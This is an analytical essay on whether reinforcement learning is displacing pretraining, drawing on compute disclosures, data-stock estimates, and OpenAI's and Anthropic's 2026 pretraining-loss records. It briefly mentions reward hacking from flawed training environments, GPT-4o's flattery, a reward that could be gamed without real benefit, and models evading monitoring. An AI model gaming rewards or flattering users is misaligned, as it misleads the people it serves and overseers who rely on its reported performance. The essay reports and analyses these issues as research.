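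Cursor's work in 2026 supports part of Ord's argument. The company, which makes programming software, used 20 times more reinforcement learning for its model Composer 1.5 than for the previous version, with the same base model, according to Digital Applied. Training after pretraining used more compute than pretraining the base model had. Composer 2.5 also kept its predecessor's base model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Cursor credited the improvement to more training, more complex environments and new learning methods. Gains therefore continued after reinforcement learning was no longer a small part of training compute. But Cursor was also training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute, as one would expect from Ord's arithmetic.

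Anthropic's figures are evidence against the broader conclusion that progress must slow once further increases in reinforcement learning compute become expensive. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Ord put the pretraining of the o3 era at roughly 10²⁵ operations. Anthropic attributes this efficiency to rapid progress in algorithms, which no one can predict from a chart made in 2024 or 2025. Ord is still right that once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, a further tenfold increase is expensive.

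### How developers divide their compute

In mid-2025, SemiAnalysis said that spending on reinforcement learning was generally small compared with pretraining. Khatri and colleagues estimate that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. DeepSeek's late-2025 report on V3.2 puts all training after pretraining at more than 10% of the pretraining amount. A chart from xAI's July 2025 launch video for Grok 4, reproduced by Ord, appears to show equal amounts for reinforcement learning and pretraining. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* cites a graphic in which Cursor's own training makes up about 85% of Composer 2.5's total.

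| Model | Disclosed amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 1.6% of pretraining | reinforcement learning |
| R1-Zero | 3.75% of pretraining | reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | over 10% of pretraining | all later training |
| Grok 4 | about equal to pretraining | reinforcement learning, judging by a chart |
| Composer 1.5 | more than pretraining | all later training |
| Composer 2.5 | about 85% of the total | Cursor's additional training and reinforcement learning |

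These figures suggest a rapid rise, but they measure different things. Cursor's later models also start from a base model that another company had paid to pretrain, and their additional training isn't all reinforcement learning. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes further pretraining on code before reinforcement learning, and reports that a lower pretraining loss led to better results afterwards.

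Using a large part of a compute budget for reinforcement learning is not necessarily the best choice. In chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, longer pretraining consistently raised the share of puzzles a model could solve given many attempts.

The largest developers disclose very little. OpenAI's first o1 chart had no numbers on its compute axes, and for o3 the company gave a multiple but not the baseline. Meta's charts show training steps, which require more compute as attempts get longer. For a later version, Muse Spark 1.2, Meta said that it had "significantly scaled up" training compute on programming tasks (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*). Outside researchers can't easily fill these gaps with experiments. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) warns that training of this kind at the scale of the leading models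 is quickly becoming too expensive for them, as pretraining had by early 2023.

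## The OpenAI and Anthropic loss records: is reinforcement learning displacing pretraining?

Compute figures show how much computation developers use for each stage of training, but not how much each stage adds to a model's abilities. Better evidence came on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, and on 4 December, when Anthropic responded with the same kind of record for Claude. These records help test the claim that reinforcement learning is displacing pretraining as the main source of progress because developers are running out of human text.

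### The argument for displacement

The argument has three premises:

1. The stock of useful human text is finite.
2. Training sets grow faster than people write new text, so developers will use up the stock.
3. Scored attempts are a new source of data, and they get better as the model does.

If all three premises hold, pretraining should stall and reinforcement learning should account for a growing share of progress. This doesn't strictly follow, because developers might get more out of the text they already have or pretrain on text that models write. The third premise also depends on a supply of practice tasks, which is hard to expand outside software.

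### How much text is left

The best-known estimate of when training text will run out comes from *Will we run out of data?*, by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. The first version, from 2022, predicted that developers would use up high-quality text, such as books and scientific papers, by about 2026. The 2024 revision was less pessimistic, partly because carefully filtered web pages had worked well as training data. Muennighoff and colleagues had also found, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on new text.

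The revised version estimated that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens of text. After adjusting for quality and repetition, it estimated a usable stock of about 300 trillion, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If trends continued, developers would be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if they trained small models on extra text.

December 2026 falls at the start of that period, so it is too early to say whether the revised forecast was right. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion in 2025, 2.4 times as many. If training sets kept growing at that rate each year, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in late 2027. The leading American developers no longer publish the size of their training sets.

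Patel and Han (2026) say in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that leading models train on up to 100 times as much text as would give the lowest loss for the compute used. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, or 2 trillion tokens for a model with 100 billion parameters. A hundred times that is 200 trillion, most of the estimated stock of text. Developers accept this inefficiency because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run, both to serve customers and to generate attempts in reinforcement learning. In this respect, reinforcement learning increases the demand for pretraining text.

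Patel and Han also measured how much pretraining has gained from better data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model design and a public collection of text, then trained small models using different combinations of the two. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, because comparing losses would have been unfair when the models were trained on different text. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, which implies that together they cut the compute by a factor of about 44.

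The data had improved in quality as well as quantity. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later collections drew on the whole web and used trained filters to predict which pages would improve a model. Developers can therefore make progress without any new writing, though Patel and Han point out that selecting from a fixed set of data can improve it only up to a limit. They also warn that filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

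### Silver and Sutton's "era of experience"

The most influential case for the third premise is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), by David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They divide recent AI into periods. In the era of simulation, programs such as AlphaZero mastered games but could not carry their skill over to open-ended problems. In the era of human data, language models became general by imitating people. Silver and Sutton argue that learning from human data is reaching its limits in mathematics, programming and science, because developers have used, or will soon use, most of the high-quality text, and because imitation cannot produce new discoveries.

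They conclude that AI needs a source of data that improves as the system gets stronger, and that any fixed procedure for generating data will soon fall behind the model. Their example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then produced 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

The essay proposes more than training on checkable problems. It describes four changes:

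- Agents would learn over months or years of continuous activity, whereas today's models mostly handle short, separate conversations.
- They would act on the world through software, sensors and laboratory equipment, and would not be limited to exchanging text with people.
- Their rewards would come from measured consequences instead of a person's advance opinion. An expert who reads a cake recipe can only guess at the result, while someone who eats the cake knows whether it is good.
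- They would develop ways of reasoning that need not resemble human thought.

Silver and Sutton suggest keeping the rewards in line with what people want by having a user set the general goal and a separate network learn which measurements serve it. For a fitness goal, the measurements might be heart rate and hours of sleep. The network would adjust its choice of measurements according to how satisfied the user was.

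That proposal would again base part of the score on human opinion, which has the weaknesses that GPT-4o's flattery exposed. Measured rewards can also fail, since an agent could raise a user's sleep score without improving their health. The essay gives strong examples of superhuman results from experience, but nearly all come from games and mathematics, where a program can easily score millions of attempts.

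### Sutton's objection to current language models

Reinforcement learning for language models grew quickly after the essay appeared, but Sutton did not consider this the change he had called for. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. They have no goal outside the text, so nothing that happens afterwards can count as evidence that they were wrong. Above all, they stop learning when training ends. Animals and people keep learning from the results of their actions, but the mistakes a language model makes after training do not change its parameters.

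The first part of this objection applies more to base models than to R1-Zero or a coding agent, which had a goal, passing the check, and learned from whether they reached it. The point about continual learning is harder to answer, because R1-Zero's parameters stayed fixed after it had learned from millions of attempts at separate questions. AlphaProof is a partial exception because it trains on variants of a problem during a test, but this training is narrow and slow.

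Sutton's objection separates two claims about displacement. Developers have clearly moved effort towards learning from scored attempts, but they have not moved to agents that keep learning throughout deployment. The growth of learning from scored attempts is therefore weak evidence for the era that the essay predicts.

### The index behind the comparison

Comparing loss with ability requires a single measure of ability. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, used a version of it for Anthropic's response to OpenAI.

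The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A program finds the values that best fit all the known scores. With invented benchmarks that both have a slope of 0.1, the formula gives:

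| Capability | Easy benchmark (difficulty 110) | Hard benchmark (difficulty 140) |
|---|---|---|
| 127 | 85% | 21% |
| 142.5 | 96% | 56% |
| 149 | 98% | 71% |

*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that the program can estimate a model's capability from any subset of the tests. The index therefore keeps working after old benchmarks become too easy. Its units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

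Epoch AI created the public version, and Anthropic extended it with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Few models have results on both the public and the internal benchmarks, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

### Large gains at nearly equal loss

The clearest evidence for displacement is a set of OpenAI models with almost the same pretraining loss but very different abilities. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used. The last column adds the public index as Epoch AI published it.

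| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 | 128–130 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 142 |

From GPT-4o to o3, scores on Anthropic's index rose by 22 points, slightly more than the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the public scale. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. The public index gives similar results, and its margins of error are too small to explain the differences. Its range is 143.9 to 148.9 for o3 and 131.4 to 139.3 for GPT-4.5. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do but not the most.

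The nearly equal losses are unsurprising, because they were measured on base models, before any reinforcement learning, and SemiAnalysis had reported that o1 and o3 share GPT-4o's base. This makes the comparison close to a controlled experiment in which pretraining stays fixed and everything afterwards changes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI could also have improved its algorithms and fine-tuning data, and o1 and o3 think at length before they answer. As Ord had argued, much of the benefit of reasoning models comes from that extra thinking.

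Better pretraining also still helped. GPT-4.5, which was not trained as a reasoning model, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index, with a loss only about 0.03 lower. Reinforcement learning on GPT-4o's base gave a larger gain, but this comparison has no score for a reasoning model built on GPT-4.5. The chess study by Shen and colleagues did compare models with different pretraining losses after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and those with lower losses ended up stronger.

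Up to the end of 2025, OpenAI's longer record fits the displacement argument well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Over the same period, the public index rose from 126 to 152. He infers that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came after pretraining.

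Across the wider industry, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared several ways to describe the trend on four measures of ability. On three of them, separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit best. Reasoning models started with a sudden jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. This is a correlation, but it is hard to explain if reinforcement learning contributed little.

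### OpenAI's loss falls faster in 2026

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell sharply after 2025, though it should have stayed almost flat if human text were running out. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record for the evaluator METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models, all tested on the same code from OpenAI's own software, which OpenAI kept out of training. They fitted two straight lines and found that the slope changed in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. The calculation leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model.

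At the new rate, the loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months from February to November, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. The usual scaling law instead predicts that when compute grows by a constant factor each year, each year's improvement will be smaller than the last.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several points on the curve. A loss can be converted into the typical probability that the model gives to the true next token (the geometric mean) and into bits per token:

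| Point on OpenAI's curve | Loss | Typical probability | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | 1.43 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | 1.31 |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% | 1.10 |
| Range where OpenAI expects further large changes | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | 0.98–1.01 |

The last column reflects an old result in information theory, that any model that predicts text can also be used to compress it. If both models use the same tokens, the model at 0.76 could compress OpenAI's code into 23% less space than GPT-3.5 could.

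In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), bases his view of AI on this equivalence. He thinks a model's intelligence comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data, and that other methods mostly harness that intelligence. On this view, reinforcement learning made good use of GPT-4o's base but still needed it. Raschka holds a similar position and reads the record as proof that pretraining never plateaued. That describes 2026 well but goes too far for 2023 to 2025, when OpenAI's curve was close to flat.

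Ability also kept rising in 2026, so the faster fall in loss did not weaken later training. GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, scored 158.6 on the public index, according to Epoch AI. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra then reached 166. These gains coincide with both better base models and more reinforcement learning, and the published figures can't separate their effects.

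### Doubts about the measurements

Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how a program splits text into tokens. Suppose a model's negative log probabilities add up to 91 over a passage of 100 tokens, which gives a loss of 0.91. If another vocabulary splits the same passage into 90 longer tokens, an equally good model has a loss of 1.01. OpenAI roughly doubled its vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz raises the concern that the chart may not correct for this. Without a correction, GPT-4o would look worse than it is, and the flat stretch after GPT-4 would hide some real progress. This shouldn't affect comparisons of GPT-4o with o1 and o3 if all three use the same base model.

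The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and Ord has suggested that the curve's shape might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz considers this possible but unlikely. A small test set can make every model look somewhat better or worse, but because all the models are tested on the same code, much of this error cancels out when they are compared.

A more serious limitation is that the test consists only of code. Raschka mentions that developers adjust the share of code in the training text. A company that added more code would lower its loss on this test without necessarily improving its predictions of text about history or medicine. If some of the test code came from AI, models trained on AI-written code would have a further advantage. The sharp fall therefore shows that OpenAI's base models got much better at predicting code like the company's own, but how much they improved on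 other text is less certain.

Anthropic's loss curve, which runs from the first Claude to its latest internal models, also falls over time. However, Anthropic measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their loss values.

### Why the loss may have fallen faster

One explanation is that AI now speeds up AI research. METR had found evidence of this at Anthropic, and Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That evidence concerns what Anthropic's models can do, not OpenAI's pretraining loss. Pachocki wrote that AI could bring an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which suggests he did not think this had happened yet.

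The forum user gw (2026) suggests a simpler explanation in *gw's Shortform*, that OpenAI was catching up. By this account, the company failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements. A model internally called Spud then combined those improvements around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's chart. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then OpenAI also had far more computing power than its earlier base models had used, so it could scale up again within months. gw doesn't claim that this explanation is certain, but says that others have to do better.

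Catching up also offers a different explanation for the flat years. If gw is right, the loss stopped falling because OpenAI had trouble with its larger training runs, not because the company lacked text. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 would then show what reinforcement learning can do with an old base model while pretraining is stalled.

Anthropic's history somewhat supports this kind of explanation. The company attributed Claude Mythos Preview's large jump in ability to human research, according to a passage quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. It had interviewed the people involved, who said that AI did not help them significantly, but it did not publish the details. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt speculated that Anthropic had scaled up or improved its pretraining.

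Another interpretation is that reinforcement learning played the main role at Anthropic. A late-2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) points out that each company's rate of improvement on the public index sped up only once, by a factor of about two, at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. Observers credited reasoning models for the first speedup and AI-assisted research for the second, but both may reflect large-scale reinforcement learning arriving at different times. This interpretation concerns ability, not loss, so it is compatible with gw's account of OpenAI.

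These explanations predict different losses for 2027. If OpenAI was using up a backlog, the loss should soon return to a slower decline. If AI is doing more of the research, the decline should continue or speed up. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the 2026 rate and more than three years at the earlier rate.

### How limits on loss could favour reinforcement learning

OpenAI published its record as part of a safety proposal. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan welcomed the disclosure but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

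The most obvious problem is that loss doesn't reflect anything done after pretraining. A loss limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

Developers could also make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to the first Z in the test text, making its loss infinite even if it were very capable. A subtler version would give the true token a probability of one in a million at 1% of positions. This would raise the average loss by up to 0.14, nearly the whole difference between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76. Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors would catch crude tricks, but that it can be unclear what counts as a trick. A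 company might have good reasons to change its vocabulary or training objective.

Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and some evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. This fits the experiments on reward hacking, where training on exploitable tasks led to wider misbehaviour. Faisal says companies might also choose smaller pretrained models and train them much harder afterwards.

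The warning assumes that companies can replace lost pretraining with more reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues consider this plausible because they think existing base models may already be good enough for further training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build even stronger systems. They still support a limit on loss as part of a larger agreement, since slowing one route to more capable AI would gain some time. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them, then advance very quickly once the limit ended. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also notes this incentive.

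Kaplan proposes tracking loss alongside the abilities of finished models, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. His concern about reinforcement learning is credible because his company, Anthropic, depends on it, though Anthropic also competes with OpenAI and has an interest in which limits the industry adopts. Neither company has published an experiment comparing the risks of two equally capable models, one with more pretraining and the other with more reinforcement learning.

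### How the two stages are merging

Reinforcement learning and pretraining are sometimes combined, so the question of which is displacing the other does not always apply. InstructGPT was already trained on pretraining text and its own scored outputs in the same updates, and newer methods combine the two more closely.

In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), Dong, Dong and colleagues turned ordinary text into practice tasks. The model reads a passage, writes out some reasoning and predicts what comes next. It earns a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the text and 0 otherwise. Because the text supplies the answers, the method needs no separate set of problems. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason, using mathematical text from which they had removed the tokens that were easy to predict. After training, the model predicted the next token more accurately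 with reasoning than it had without reasoning.

In *RLP*, Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) replaced the pass or fail score with a graded one:

reward = log(probability of the true token after reasoning) − log(probability without reasoning)

If the model gives the true token a probability of 5% without reasoning and 20% after reasoning, the reward is 1.39. If the reasoning instead lowers the probability to 2%, the reward is −0.92. The model therefore gets a useful signal even when it would not have guessed the token. The method raised a 12-billion-parameter model's average score on a set of mathematics and science tests from 43% to 61% when applied late in pretraining.

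Both methods take a lot of compute. If the model wrote 500 tokens of reasoning for each token of text, it would have to write 500 trillion tokens to get through one trillion. Developers can therefore use these methods only on a small part of the pretraining text, such as the tokens that are hardest to predict.

Reinforcement learning can also start before pretraining is complete. In *RL Excursions during Pretraining*, Bansal and colleagues pretrained a model with about 1 billion parameters and applied reinforcement learning to versions saved along the way. On school mathematics, reinforcement learning began to help well before the end of pretraining. The model first had to be able to solve some of the problems, but this took less pretraining than the usual order of the stages suggests. The experiment was small, and its pretraining text was unusually rich in mathematics, so it provides little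 evidence about harder tasks.

The most common way to merge the stages is to add model-written text to the pretraining data. Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes rewriting knowledge-rich text in different styles, so that the model trains on the same facts in new words. In a test of factual knowledge, a model trained ten times on the original text answered 23.8% of questions correctly, while a model trained once on each of ten rewritings answered 28.9%. Rewriting allows more training on the same human text, although it adds no new facts.

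*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) showed that when each model learns from the previous one's output, unusual cases gradually disappear from the text and quality falls. Later work found that keeping the original human text in the mixture largely prevents this. A scorer gives further protection, because once a proof checker or test program has accepted a solution, the next model can learn from it much as it would from a correct human one.

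Pretraining on accepted solutions is expert iteration on a larger scale, with a later base model as the apprentice. Patel and Han say that the leading laboratories obviously use synthetic data widely, but they did not test how far such data can extend a dataset without making the model worse.

This practice makes it harder to judge from pretraining loss whether reinforcement learning is displacing pretraining. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 allow a fairly clean comparison because they apparently share one base model. But if a newer base model has learned from an earlier model's checked programs, its lower loss on code may partly result from reinforcement learning. To separate the effects of reinforcement learning and pretraining, a developer would have to pretrain the same model with and without those programs and publish both losses.
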